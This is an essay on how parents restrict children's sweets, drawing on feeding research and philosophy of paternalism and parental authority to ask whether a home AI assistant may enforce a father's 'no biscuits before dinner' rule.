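Parents restrict food in different ways. In 2006 Ogden, Reynolds and Smith distinguished overt control, which the child notices, from covert control, which the child doesn't. Telling a girl she can't have biscuits before dinner is overt, while not buying biscuits or avoiding restaurants that serve mostly unhealthy food is covert. Aprifel's *The role of parental control practices in children’s BMI and diet* reports that in Ogden's research children under more covert control ate fewer unhealthy snacks, while those under more overt control ate more healthy ones. On that evidence, overt control is not simply worse than covert control. These were survey associations, though, and parents who keep biscuits out of the house may differ from other parents in many other ways.

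Longitudinal studies also support keeping little sugary food at home. Hübner and Bartelmeß found that every significant link between low availability of such food and children's outcomes was favourable. Children who had less of it at home later ate fewer unhealthy snacks, and their preference for sweets fell. The studies did not find an effect on BMI. Low availability is also practical because a girl who opens the cupboard and finds crackers has not been refused anything, so she has no rule to resent. Whether it is honest to hide a limit from her is a separate question about how far a parent's authority extends.

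The father's rule is overt but not necessarily coercive. Hübner and Bartelmeß class restriction as coercive control, along with bribes and threats, but they class "rules and limits" as structure, along with monitoring and food availability. The difference is partly in how the parent applies the limit. A predictable rule that the girl can plan around sounds like structure, while snatching a biscuit from her hand sounds like coercion. Questionnaires don't reliably separate the two. The British twin research measured restriction with statements such as "I limit my child's access to sugary foods", which either kind of father could agree with.

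Ellyn Satter, an American dietitian, proposed a "division of responsibility" in which the parent decides what food to serve, when and where, and the child decides whether to eat it and how much. *The Clean Plate Club*, on the American Academy of Pediatrics' website for parents, recommends a version of this. Under Satter's scheme, the father can refuse biscuits at five because he sets snack times. But his "one sweet" rule is stricter than the scheme because it also fixes the amount, which Satter leaves to the child.

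There is little direct evidence for the scheme. The Ellyn Satter Institute describes Satter's visits to 30 homes in California, where she watched parents insist on one bite of everything and interrupt their children's conversation to talk about vegetables. Her observations suggest that parents interfere too much, but without a comparison group, they can't show that children eat better when parents stop.

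Other research supports parts of the scheme. Galloway's experiment suggests that a child eats better when adults let her decide how much to eat. The results on availability, and some on permissive parents, support giving parents control over what comes into the house. In one study in Hübner and Bartelmeß's review, children whose parents let them choose food freely later had a higher BMI and more body fat than children whose parents allowed them less choice. The scheme seems a sensible default on this evidence, but it combines separate findings, and nobody in these studies tested it as a whole.

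### From the father's rule to the assistant's refusal

A father who wants his daughter to eat less sugar has good reason to start by buying less of it. He has less reason to forbid biscuits she knows are in the cupboard, since a visible ban may make her want them more. If he keeps some in the house, a moderate and predictable rule looks safer than a total ban or no rule. I wouldn't rely on the evidence for more than that, because none of these studies shows that one sweet a day is better than two, or that five o'clock is worse than seven.

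Very strict rules can make children want to overeat or eat in secret, and this risk grows as they get older. In *Factors that influence snacking behaviors among urban Indian adolescents*, a 15-year-old boy said that a limit of two biscuits and two or three chocolates a week made him angry, and that he felt like eating a whole packet in a day. Other teenagers in the interviews resented their parents' rules and ate snacks in secret. These accounts can't show how common such reactions are, but secret eating is a concern because a parent or an assistant would find it hard to detect.

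In one study in Hübner and Bartelmeß's review, girls whose mothers taught them about the health effects of sugary food at age 5 were more willing to work for a food reward a year later. Explaining a rule may still be better than just imposing it, and a single result about five-year-olds is no reason to refuse an honest answer when a nine-year-old asks why she can't have something. But it does count a little against an assistant volunteering a lesson on sugar every time she mentions biscuits. Parents can also set an example, which an assistant can't do because it doesn't eat. In another study in the review, children whose parents ate healthily went on to eat more healthy food.

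In all of this research, people did the feeding and the refusing, so it doesn't show what happens when a machine refuses a child. An assistant might apply the rule more evenly than a tired father, and the girl might come to accept it as fixed. Or she might ask the assistant twenty times in an afternoon, because it never gets cross, and end up thinking about biscuits far more. She might also blame her father less, or more, for having a device say no on his behalf.

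Researchers could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning families to have either a parent or an assistant apply the same snack rule for a few months, with a third group that kept fewer sweets at home. They would need to record how often the children asked for the restricted food, how much they wanted it, and what they ate at a friend's house, where neither the parent nor the assistant controls the food.

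## When may a child's choice be overridden for the child's own good?

A limit on sweets may do the father's daughter some good, though feeding research suggests the effect is small. But the benefit alone doesn't show that he may impose the limit. Biscuits are bad for adults' teeth too, yet few people think a man may lock the cupboard to stop his wife from eating them. Philosophers usually explain the difference by pointing to abilities children haven't yet developed, but this explanation is weaker than most parents would expect.

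### What paternalism is

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines an act or omission as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, lacks her consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will improve her welfare or promote her interests, values or good. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism towards Children*, uses similar but looser components: some interference, some disregard for the person's will and some benevolent reason. Philosophers disagree about what satisfies each component.

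The word "only" matters when a father has several motives. If he rations his daughter's biscuits so that his son gets some too, he isn't acting paternalistically, and he can defend the rule as fair. If he does it partly for her teeth and partly to save money on groceries, a defence of paternalism covers just the first reason. Dworkin wonders whether "only" is too strict.

Limits that the girl never notices are hard to classify. If her father quietly stops buying biscuits, she has neither agreed nor objected. Grill reports that some philosophers call an interference paternalistic only if it goes against the person's actual will, while others include any interference that takes no account of it. The narrower view matches the ordinary idea of overriding a choice, and on that view the father has not overridden hers.

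Refusing a child a biscuit may not look like interference. Dworkin's clear cases of interference include lying, threatening force and imposing requirements. He is less sure about a father who leaves one child's inheritance to a sibling to manage, because the first child had no legal claim to the money. The girl likewise has no obvious claim to biscuits her father bought. But her father has also made a rule that he expects her to obey, and this is a requirement no matter who enforces it.

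Whether the assistant also interferes depends on what the child could do without it. An assistant that won't fetch biscuits from an open cupboard within her reach leaves her as free as she was. But if it controls the cupboard's lock, its refusal keeps her out, even though it does nothing. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a definition that covers this case, since it includes omissions that limit a person's liberty or interfere with her decision-making. A robot that fetches everything from a high shelf except the biscuits seems closer to the locked cupboard case, because she depends on the robot to reach that shelf.

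Suggesting an apple is different. John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* (1859) is the starting point for most of this debate, allowed arguing with people and persuading them for their own good, even when they would rather not listen. Some recent philosophers think that persuasion and "nudges", such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria, can also be paternalistic. Lying to the girl that the biscuits have run out is plainly interference. Morrow (2023), in *Children's Normative Evaluations of Pro- and Anti-Autonomy Decisions*, cites research in which people resented well-meant lies even when the lies got them what they wanted.

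### Mistakes and real choices

In Mill's best-known example, a man is about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. A bystander may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher who developed Mill's view, called this soft paternalism, which is interference with a choice that isn't really voluntary. Hard paternalism is interference with a choice made freely and knowingly. If the girl has a nut allergy and doesn't know that the biscuits contain hazelnuts, an assistant that keeps them from her is practising soft paternalism, and hardly anyone would object.

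Grill argues that Feinberg's theory doesn't support the claim that all paternalism towards children is soft. Feinberg thought that a choice could fail to be voluntary because of coercion, manipulation, ignorance or a temporary distortion such as fatigue, or because the person lacked basic competence, as infants do. None of these clearly applies to a nine-year-old who knows what a biscuit is and when dinner will be. She knows less than her father about tooth decay, but choosing a snack takes much less knowledge than choosing a mortgage. Her choice may be impulsive, but Feinberg compares people with their own normal state, so if she is normally impulsive, the choice still counts as voluntary. When her father refuses her the biscuits, then, he is usually practising hard paternalism.

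It also matters whether the father is overriding the child's aims or only her way of pursuing them. Suppose she said at lunch that she wanted to be hungry for pancakes tonight. Refusing her biscuits at five would then protect her own aim. Dworkin calls the view that permits only this kind of interference weak paternalism. Strong paternalism also permits overriding a person's aims, and the father needs it to justify refusing her if she has thought about the pancakes and still prefers the biscuits.

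### The argument from capacity

The usual case for treating children differently has four steps.

1. An adult's choices about her own life have authority because she can judge what is good for her and act on that judgement.
2. A child can't yet do this, or can't do it well enough.
3. A person who can't do it will often harm herself by her choices, and overriding them takes little of value from her.
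4. Adults may therefore protect a child from her own choices in ways that would be wrong between adults.

Mill held that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, but he wrote that children "must be protected against their own actions". On his view, anyone who objects to this protection bears the burden of proof.

The claim about what children can't do is only partly true of nine-year-olds. Godwin (2020), in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, cites an experiment in which researchers described future situations to young children and asked what they would need to take. 74% of the three-year-olds and 97% of the five-year-olds chose correctly. Grill cites the philosopher Amy Mullin, who argues that children under ten already have some autonomy in parts of their lives because they can hold to a goal and understand how their actions help or hinder it. Food may be one of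 those parts. Morrow describes a study in which children who received nutritional information chose healthier food for themselves than their mothers had planned to give them. But the children Lim and colleagues scanned knew which foods were healthy and still mostly chose by taste.

Godwin, a legal scholar at Yale, accepts that children on average choose worse than adults but denies that this justifies a different standard for them. She separates the capacity to make a good decision from the capacity to carry it out, and imagines three townspeople whose sugary diets will give them diabetes. The first doesn't believe that sugar contributes to the disease. The second accepts the evidence and wants to stop, but can't resist. The third can both make a good decision and carry it out, so coercing her would humiliate her for no benefit. The girl at the cupboard could resemble any of them, depending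 on whether she disputes her father's reason or accepts it and wants the biscuits anyway.

In another of Godwin's cases, two women and two girls follow the same risky diet. Mild coercion would get all four to change it, but an educational webpage would be enough for one woman and one girl. If capacity is what matters, nobody should coerce the girl who would respond to the webpage, and there is as much reason to coerce the other woman as the other girl. Yet most people would be willing to coerce both girls and neither woman. Godwin concludes that they are relying on childhood itself, when the capacity argument was supposed to explain why childhood matters.

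Her hardest case concerns a 12-year-old and a 42-year-old with identical foot infections. Each has a 99% chance of survival with amputation and a 50% chance with antibiotics. Both understand this and choose antibiotics. The doctor thinks both are choosing badly, but treats only the adult's choice as binding. The adult may well be better at managing money or planning a career, but those abilities haven't improved this decision.

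One reply is that nobody can test everyone's capacities, so age has to be used instead. This argument works better for laws than for families. Godwin points out that people often know far more about an individual than her age, and *On Becoming an Adult* (Franklin-Hall, 2013) adds that parents can usually fit their treatment to their own child. The girl's father therefore has much less excuse for a crude rule than a company that sells one "under 13" setting to a million households.

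Another reply appeals to the special duties of parents. Godwin answers that these duties may explain who should protect a child but not when protection is permissible. Some philosophers think the relationship between parent and child also helps explain when it is permissible, so the disagreement is about how far parental authority extends.

Grill's reply seems the most convincing. He agrees that paternalism towards children needs the same kind of justification as paternalism towards adults, but says it is justified more often. Children are less prudent, so they gain more from interference. They also tend to lose less from it, because they have fewer long-term plans to disrupt, are used to adults controlling them and feel less stigma. The difference is one of degree, and it shrinks as they grow. This explains why the father may set a bedtime for his daughter and not for his brother, but it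 doesn't give him general permission to override her choices.

Godwin allows interference when the stakes are high, the imposition is small and the person hasn't thought the choice through. But she thinks people underestimate what children lose. If the main harm of paternalism is the humiliation and anguish of having someone override one's will, children suffer it too, and adults tend to find a child's embarrassment funny. She also insists that the benefits must outweigh the costs to the person herself. In the standard example, a parent makes a child eat vegetables before dessert, and the health benefit is supposed to be large and the loss of liberty trivial.

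One biscuit at five o'clock does little harm, and so does one refusal, so the way the assistant refuses could determine which is worse for the girl. A quiet "after dinner" does her very little harm. If the assistant announces over the kitchen speaker, in front of her friend, that her father doesn't allow her any more sugar today, that might harm her more than the biscuit would.

### Unfinished agents and unfinished lives

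The Kantian philosopher Tamar Schapiro defends the different standard more radically. She thinks children don't yet make choices of their own at all, good or bad. As Godwin and Franklin-Hall explain her view, an adult can stand back from her desires and decide which to act on in the light of settled values. A child is still building that standpoint, partly through play, in which she tries out being different people. Until she has built it, none of her desires counts as her own will, so overriding them doesn't violate it. On this account, the 42-year-old's bad decision about his foot is his own in a way that the 12-year-old's is not yet.

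It is hard to find a standard for authority over one's own life that adults meet and children don't. Godwin cites a twenty-year study of moral reasoning in which fewer than 10% of participants ever judged by principles that went beyond convention. A standard that requires reflective principles of one's own would therefore exclude most adults, while one that only requires putting one's impulses in some order would include a girl who gives up today's biscuit for two on Saturday. Grill adds the case of an adult who drifts between passing interests and never thinks about who he is becoming, but whose wishes we would still not think it right to disregard.

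Franklin-Hall suggests a better reason why reflection matters. Someone with no conception of herself to express in her actions can find restraint frustrating but not demeaning. This fits a toddler who screams for the packet and forgets it ten minutes later, but it is less true of a nine-year-old, who may well feel insulted when a machine treats her like a baby.

His own theory uses stages of life instead of capacities. He distinguishes control over what one does now from "life authorship", or control over the shape of one's life, such as one's work, family and values. Imposing a teenager's restrictions on a forty-year-old would interrupt a life already under way. Early in life, the same restrictions can prepare a person for an independence that everyone knows is coming. So a parent may be stricter with a sixteen-year-old than with a twenty-two-year-old, even if she admits that the younger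 one is more mature.

Franklin-Hall designed this argument for 14- to 18-year-olds, and he finds the capacity argument convincing for younger children. But a nine-year-old is even closer to the beginning of her life, so his argument should cover her too. It gives Godwin the reason she asked for to apply different standards without relying on different abilities. It is less helpful for individual decisions. Almost no decision about biscuits affects the course of a child's life, so a parent could refuse every request for years without violating life authorship, yet he would still seem unreasonable.

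Franklin-Hall requires that the interference be likely to benefit the young person, and he doesn't defend restricting those who would do best by deciding for themselves, even if only by learning from their mistakes. The restrictions must also end as a matter of course. A parent tends to relax rules without much thought as a child grows up, but a setting on a kitchen assistant stays the same until somebody remembers to change it.

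Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that parents should not close off choices the child will be entitled to make as an adult. The idea is plausible for schooling or irreversible surgery, but critics have questioned how much it requires. Grill doubts that there must be one moment when a person has as many options as possible, or that it should come at eighteen, since people usually choose better at thirty. Franklin-Hall thinks that a young adult needs an adequate range of options, not the widest possible one, so a parent may stop a teenager from leaving school for a career in sport.

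Neither eating a biscuit nor being refused one limits a child's future. Feinberg's right to an open future would matter if a child's diet threatened serious illness, but it gives the father of a girl with ordinary teeth and an ordinary appetite no reason to prefer one sweet a day to two. Feinberg also thought that children acquire most of their rights to decide for themselves by "ten or twelve". On the strictest reading, the girl will acquire most of those rights in about a year.

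### Mullin's conditions and the father's rule

Grill and Godwin both want each case justified individually, and Mullin offers a way to do this. According to Morrow's summary of Mullin's 2014 paper, paternalism towards a child is justifiable only if it meets five conditions. The adult must intend it for the child's own good, and the child must lack the resources or ability to make a good decision. The paternalism must also respect the capacities the child has, acknowledge the adult's possible limitations, and not hinder the further development of the child's autonomy.

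The father's intention is the easiest condition to check, at least for him. He meets it if he wants to protect her teeth or appetite, but not if his rule is meant mainly to prevent arguments.

Whether a child can decide well depends on the decision. A nine-year-old with unlimited biscuits will probably eat more than is good for her, but she can decide well enough which sweet to have or whether to share it. Her inability to decide well is therefore a better reason to limit how much she eats than to control every detail.

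Respecting her capacities means fitting the rule to this particular girl. *Paternalism and the Moral Status of Children*, a doctoral thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, similarly argues that paternalism should match a child's stage of development and competence. If she can plan ahead, she should be able to save today's sweet for tomorrow's film, and if she can argue, someone should listen. *How Should Children Be Heard? (2003)* distinguishes an authoritative view, which settles what happens, from a consultative one, which the person has a right to express but which doesn't settle the matter by itself. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes, gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them freely in all matters affecting her. At nine, her view of the rule should be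 at least consultative. An assistant that repeats the rule should also pass her objection on or tell her to take it up with her father, so that someone considers it.

The condition about the adult's limitations is easy to neglect. The father could be wrong about sugar, on which official bodies disagree, or about his daughter, who may have skipped lunch. Parents may also override their children's choices too readily. Morrow cites a study in which most parents were willing to pay to replace their children's choices in a task about waiting for a reward. A father who says "one a day, unless there's a good reason" acknowledges that he can't foresee everything. When he has an assistant apply the rule, he adds its limitations to his own, because it has even less information than he does about whether his daughter ate lunch.

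The rule meets the condition about her development only if it leaves her something to decide. "One sweet a day, after dinner" can do this because it sets the number and the time but leaves the choice of sweet open. If her father also chooses the sweet and the assistant dispenses it at seven, she has nothing left to decide.

The father's rule is justified if he means it for her own good, keeps it flexible and loosens it as she grows. Children seem to accept this kind of reasoning. Morrow asked 113 children aged 4 to 9 to judge carers who overrode a child's choice of snack or playground. The children rated overriding more favourably than giving way when it clearly benefited the child, and less favourably when it didn't. Adults judged the same way. But the child in the beneficial stories lacked some information and would otherwise have agreed with the carer, so this is evidence about soft paternalism.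 It doesn't show that children approve of a father who refuses a girl who knows exactly what she is asking for.

Even a justified refusal may be regrettable. Fives (2018) argues in *Paternalism and moral conflict* that parental paternalism is a prima facie wrong, meaning that there is always some moral reason against it, even when the reasons for it are stronger. If so, the girl is owed an explanation, and perhaps some sympathy, even though the refusal was correct.

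### The case against coercing children at all

Some people think that parents shouldn't impose dietary limits in the first place. Taking Children Seriously, a movement that opposes coercing children, even about food, answers its critics in *Why allow minors to disregard the guidance of their elders*. One critic says that parents deserve something in return for their efforts. The movement replies that parents chose to have children, but the children didn't choose their parents, so the parents' efforts can't oblige them to obey. Another critic fears that children who are allowed to ignore their parents will lose the natural connection that makes them seek advice. The movement replies that a connection isn't worth preserving if it consists only of the power to compel obedience.

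Under this principle, the father may tell his daughter what he knows about teeth, suggest that she wait for the pancakes, and look for an arrangement they both like. If he can't persuade her, she may eat the biscuits. An assistant that followed the same principle would answer her questions, remind her about dinner if she wanted, and open the cupboard.

The movement's strongest claim is that the power to compel makes parents lazy about reasons. A father who can simply refuse his daughter food has no need to find out that she is hungry at five o'clock because she gives away half her lunch. Advice is also easier to trust from someone who will let you ignore it. Neither point assumes that children are as prudent as adults. Godwin's argument strengthens both, since most of us would try persuasion first with an adult who ate just as badly.

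The argument about effort, however, works only against parents who want obedience as repayment, not against a father who refuses his daughter biscuits for her own sake. Persuasion also needs time and a child who can follow it, so it is no use when a toddler is reaching for a bottle of bleach. Stopping the toddler could count as soft paternalism, because the toddler doesn't know what bleach is. That justification doesn't cover stopping a nine-year-old who knows that sugar rots teeth, has listened to the argument and still eats six biscuits every afternoon.

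Removing the father's rule would also leave her exposed to other people's influence. Biscuit companies advertise to her, and companies may pay to influence what an assistant suggests. A parent who relies only on persuasion has to compete with professional marketers.

The movement's case is stronger for a single snack than for a habit, and stronger for a nine-year-old than for a three-year-old. We don't yet know whether patient discussion would keep a nine-year-old's diet about as healthy as a mild rule does. We can't infer the answer from the link between free choice of food and later body fat, because letting a child choose freely is different from discussing every choice with her.

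### What practice in choosing is worth

*Circumscribed Autonomy* argues that children become autonomous adults only if we treat them as though already partly autonomous. This seems right about most skills. A girl who has never handled money won't manage a salary well at twenty-two, and it would be odd if food were an exception. But feeding researchers have mostly measured what children eat and weigh, not how well they later decide for themselves, so the argument about food rests more on analogy than evidence.

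A child can follow a rule and still become autonomous. Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste (2024), who review research on adolescents, distinguish autonomy as independence from autonomy as volitional functioning, which roughly means acting willingly, for reasons one accepts. A girl who waits until after dinner because she sees the point of the rule is acting volitionally, though not independently. If she waits only because the lock is shut, she is acting neither volitionally nor independently.

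A child learns most from making her own choices when the results come soon enough for her to notice them. If she eats three biscuits at five and can't finish her pancakes at seven, she can work out what happened. She can't learn about tooth decay this way, because a cavity appears months later and she won't connect it with any particular afternoon. She therefore has more to gain from being allowed to make mistakes about appetite than about teeth, so a father who worries mainly about spoiled dinners has a weaker case for a strict rule than he might think.

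A rule that leaves a child no choices deprives her of this practice. It may also teach her to look for ways around it, like the Indian teenagers who snacked in secret, and it stops working when she goes to a friend's house. Fathers sometimes forget a rule or give in, which gives a child a fair amount of unplanned practice. An assistant that always enforced the rule could remove those chances to practise, so the father would have to deliberately leave her some choices.

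A parent can share the decision with the child. Tucker, in *Developing Autonomy and Transitional Paternalism*, discusses Neil Manson's proposal that adults and adolescents who are not yet fully independent share the power to decide about medical treatment. The stakes are far lower with sweets, so sharing could start at a younger age. A father might allow his daughter seven sweets a week and let her decide when to eat them, with the assistant keeping count. If she finished them by Thursday, he would have to refuse her an eighth on Friday, even if she complained. He would also have to accept that on some evenings she will not want her dinner.

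## How far does a parent's authority reach, and can an assistant carry it?

A father who refuses his daughter an eighth sweet is using parental authority, which is a parent's right to make certain decisions for a child and to have other people respect them. A neighbour who knew as much about sugar and meant as well would not have the right to make that decision for her. The difference must involve her father, since she is just as impatient and inexperienced when she is with the neighbour. Whether he can delegate this authority to a kitchen assistant depends on where it comes from.

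### Where the authority comes from

Few philosophers now think that children are their parents' property. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents* lists other grounds they have offered for parental authority, including biology, the child's best interests and a social contract. *Parents’ Rights, Children’s Religion* shows why that authority needs a justification. Nobody thinks a man may raise someone else's child in his religion, so it is fair to ask why he may raise his own child in it.

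*Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity* (Brighouse and Swift, 2015) separates the right to be a parent from the rights a parent has over a child. It argues that adults have a strong interest in raising a child, which should count when a society decides who raises whom. A child whose parent is good enough therefore has no claim to the best available one. But parents' rights over their children are only those they need to look after the children's interests, because the role is "entirely fiduciary". On this view, a parent has authority over a child's food roughly as a trustee has authority over money held for someone else.

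The assistant may well know more about nutrition than the father does, but that doesn't justify letting it take over, just as being a better parent wouldn't give a neighbor the right to feed his daughter.

Brighouse and Swift are replying to Gheaus, who objects that liberals accept no other right to rule a person that rests partly on the ruler's interests. They answer that most children will grow up to want children, so an arrangement that respects this interest is better for them over a whole life. This answer is weaker for a child who will never want to be a parent. The dispute matters little for the biscuits, since both sides think that what a father may do to his daughter depends on her interests.

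Some of the father's reasons fall outside this trust. Brighouse and Swift allow that parents may also have permissions as people with projects of their own. If he is saving the biscuits for Sunday's guests, he can refuse his daughter one, as he could refuse a lodger, because the biscuits are his. Ownership covers less than parental authority does, since it gives him no say over the biscuits her grandmother brings.

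Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, argues that parents may treat their children paternalistically because of their relationship with them. Many accounts instead justify paternalism towards children by what children are like, and so need a further explanation of why strangers may not practise it. Schroeder thinks that paternalism means treating someone as if you were her parent, and that it goes wrong when you are not. A parent has what Schroeder calls a committed, forward-looking relationship of influence with the child. The parent is bound to affect who the child becomes, expects to do so for years, and has committed to it.

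The argument then depends on autonomy. Interfering with someone is objectionable when it stops her from acting on choices that come from her own self. A child's self is still forming, with her parents' help, so a parent can override a wish and turn out to have supported the choice that was really hers. When Schroeder's seven-year-old daughter asked him to help her write a book, it was probably a passing fancy. He kept her at it with later bedtimes and some pressure, and eventually she was pressing him to find the time.

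Schroeder admits that such interference is a bet. Earl Woods may have won his when he pushed his young son Tiger to practise golf, but a thousand other fathers who do the same may be losing theirs. A parent can also succeed in shaping a child and still wrong her, for example by teaching her to be happy with a low place in an unjust society. A further difficulty is Schroeder's claim that a parent's authority shrinks as his influence does, which seems to let a domineering father keep his authority over a seventeen-year-old simply by continuing to control her. Still, the account explains why a grandmother has some authority over a child and a stranger has none.

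### Whether the assistant has any of its own

If the father may refuse because of his relationship with the girl, the assistant may refuse on its own account only if it has a similar relationship with her. It plausibly influences her, because a machine she talks to every afternoon will affect what she eats and perhaps what she thinks about food. It is doubtful that the relationship looks forward, since the family may replace the assistant in three years and its maker can change it overnight. Neither the device nor its maker has committed itself to her as a parent does, by undertaking to be there and to answer for how she turns out. On Schroeder's account, influence without commitment, which an advertiser also has, gives the assistant no authority of its own.

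One could object that a nanny who stays for ten years does acquire some authority, and that nothing in the account requires her to be human. An assistant that knew a child from three to eighteen and changed as she grew might come to resemble the nanny. But its maker would have to be committed to that particular child, even when the product was no longer profitable. Schroeder suggests that opponents of state paternalism can argue that a state should not have this kind of relationship with each of its citizens. Many parents would probably say the same of a company and its customers' children.

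Brighouse and Swift's view supports the same conclusion for a different reason. They hold that children need someone who both loves and disciplines them, because discipline aims to teach them to govern themselves. A person who disciplines a child without that love may get her to comply through fear or charisma, but achieve little else. Brighouse and Swift also suspect that five parents would be too many, partly because information is lost whenever one carer hands over to another. An assistant that made its own rules for the girl would become an additional, badly informed disciplinarian.

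### Borrowing the father's authority

A babysitter needs no authority of her own to say there are no biscuits before dinner. Schroeder gives a similar example of a swimming coach, to whom parents tacitly grant authority over a child's training when they let the child join the team. An assistant that declines to fetch biscuits because the father said no can be in the same position, carrying out his decision about what is good for his daughter.

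Schroeder points out that grandparents sometimes offer children incentives that the parents don't want, and he thinks their authority can't all come from the parents. A grandmother who slips her granddaughter a toffee can appeal to her own relationship with the girl, but an assistant that did the same would have nothing to appeal to.

The father can delegate only the authority he has, so the assistant may not do anything on his behalf that he may not do himself. He must also have actually delegated that authority. Schroeder objects that if all authority outside the parents were delegated, delegation would often have to happen surprisingly easily. Setup screens make this a practical concern, because a father who ticks a box marked "healthy habits" while unpacking a speaker has hardly agreed to have a machine coach his daughter about sugar.

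Even proper delegation has a drawback. Brighouse and Swift distinguish macro-authority, over large matters such as schooling or whether a child eats meat, from micro-authority, over the daily work of regulating and disciplining her. They are open in principle to separating the large decisions from the intimate relationship. The daily refusals are presumably harder to separate from it, because a child learns through them to manage her impulses with someone who loves her. A father who has an assistant refuse sweets for him keeps his decision about them but misses the conversation with his child. Missing it occasionally matters little, but the loss is greater if it happens every day.

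### When others may set the father's decision aside

Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, gives reasons to defer to parents, including that they usually know and care most about their children, that they can weigh the needs of everyone in the family, and that families need some freedom from intrusion. The Conversation's *When parents disagree with doctors on a child's treatment* adds that parents bear the main burden of caring for the child after the decision. An assistant lacks most of these advantages, but having them doesn't make a parent always right.

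Doctors and courts commonly say they will overrule parents who act against a child's best interests. Taken literally, this standard requires parents to choose whatever benefits the child most. Diekema, an American paediatrician and ethicist, thinks hardly anyone applies it that way. When he takes his children with him on a drive to pick up a coffee, he exposes them to some danger for his own convenience, and few people think he should stay at home. What counts as "best" also depends on values. Jehovah's Witnesses may refuse a blood transfusion for their child because they sincerely believe it would cost the child salvation. Under a literal best-interests test, the father would have to replace his limit of one sweet a day with a ban if a ban were slightly better for his daughter.

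Diekema proposes a harm threshold instead. The state should override parents only when their decision significantly increases the likelihood of serious harm compared with other options. The harm must be imminent, and the intervention must be necessary, proven to work and better for the child on balance. There must be no less intrusive option acceptable to the parents. The state must also treat similar cases alike, and most parents would have to agree that it acted reasonably.

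Refusing insulin to a diabetic child clearly crosses this threshold. A harder case was that of Colin Newmark, a boy in Delaware whose parents refused chemotherapy for his lymphoma. The treatment was dangerous and gave him less than a 40% chance of survival, and the state's supreme court let the refusal stand. Diekema considers only the likely outcome in such cases, not the parents' motives. So the father's reasons for his sweets rule help determine whether it is a good use of his authority, but not whether the state may overrule him.

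Letting a child eat biscuits comes nowhere near the threshold. A father who allows his daughter six every afternoon raises her risk of tooth decay, which is a real harm but not an imminent one, and a dentist's advice is a much milder remedy than coercion. Forbidding biscuits altogether doesn't cross the threshold either. He would cross it by cutting her food until she stopped growing, or by insisting on a food to which she was dangerously allergic. A ban on sweet things could also cross it if a diabetic child's blood glucose fell too low and she needed sugar quickly. An assistant shouldn't enforce the ban then, since a glass of juice may prevent serious harm within minutes.

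In *The zone of parental discretion*, Gillam (2016) turned the idea into a procedure for hospitals. In the Pediatric Ethics Podcast's *Zone of Parental Discretion*, she recalls that discussions of a child's best interests at the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne often made no progress. The staff found it much easier to agree on whether the parents' choice would harm the child. The zone covers decisions that are not the best for the child but are not harmful either, and Gillam says that people already give parents this discretion over school, sport and food. Course materials from the University of Alberta (2018) list the claim that parents have no duty to maximise their child's wellbeing as one of the zone's foundations.

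Almost any ordinary food rule falls inside the zone of parental discretion, such as how many sweets a child may have, whether she eats meat, or whether there is pizza on Tuesdays. The University of Alberta sets out the procedure as five questions: what do the parents want, how would it affect the child, would that amount to probable significant harm, how would overriding the parents affect the child, and would that be worse? At home, overriding them is often worse. If an assistant gave the girl a biscuit her father had just refused, it would do her hardly any good and would show her that his decisions don't count in his own kitchen.

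Critics can say that "serious" harm is as vague as "best" interests. Diekema grants that people will have to interpret the term, but thinks they will at least be arguing about the right thing. Maggie Taylor, of Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, objects more fundamentally that the threshold misreads Mill, and argues that the debate should be about harms that arise when parents violate their obligations. If she is right, parents' choices aren't protected from interference just because the harm is small. That would affect the father's sweets rule only if he owed his daughter a better diet than she gets.

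These tests are for judging when the state may interfere, and *When Parents and Providers Disagree* notes that people should use a different standard when deciding for a child. A father's decision inside the zone can still be a poor one, and others may tell him so. In Relias Media's *When is it appropriate to nullify parental authority?*, Diekema said he felt strongly about sedating a child before stitching a cut, but would only discuss it with the parents because the risk of serious harm was too low to go further.

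The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child covers the same ground in four articles.

- Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" when courts, legislatures, public authorities and welfare institutions act on matters concerning children.
- Article 5 tells states to respect parents' right and duty to guide a child in keeping with her evolving capacities.
- Article 12, the source of her right to be heard, also requires due weight for her views according to her age and maturity.
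- Article 24 recognises her right to the highest attainable standard of health, including nutritious food and education about nutrition for parents and children.

Article 5 of the Convention leaves daily guidance with the father, and under Article 12 his daughter's view of the rule should count for more at nine than it did at four. Article 24 might suggest a strict assistant if read alone, but its part about education favours honest answers when she asks about sugar. The Convention binds states, and the United States has not ratified it, so an assistant's maker can't cite it to justify its own rules.

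### What "no biscuits before dinner" authorises

If the father gives the assistant this instruction, it could decline to supply the biscuits, block access to them, persuade his daughter not to want them, hide them from her or report her requests to him. He has plainly authorised it to decline, which leaves her free to open the cupboard herself and answer to him for it.

**Blocking access.** A locked cupboard takes away that choice. Parents lock cupboards too, especially to keep toddlers out, so the father may have the authority to do it. But the cupboard also stays locked when he ought to make an exception, perhaps because his daughter missed lunch or because he promised her a biscuit for the film and forgot to tell the assistant. A babysitter would use her judgement or ring him. Before he gives the assistant control of the lock, he needs to decide what else to keep in the cupboard and how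 his daughter can reach an adult. Someone also has to be able to open it in an emergency.

On Schroeder's account, changing what his daughter wants is central to the father's authority, because he has committed himself to helping shape her. That makes this part of his authority hard to delegate to an assistant. The assistant can tell her that her father thinks she won't be hungry for pancakes, and she can weigh his reason or argue with him. Coaxing her towards apples over several months goes much further, and he may not know what methods the assistant is using. For example, it might offer her dessert for finishing her vegetables, which Schroeder also counts as paternalism and which feeding researchers have weakly linked to emotional overeating.

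A religious diet helps show the difference between an assistant declining to order a food and persuading a child not to eat it. *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion* argues that parents exceed their authority to the extent that they deliberately try to influence their children's religious views. Many parents would reject this. But someone who accepts it could let a father keep pork out of his kitchen and have the assistant decline to order it, yet object if he had the assistant teach his daughter that eating pork is a sin.

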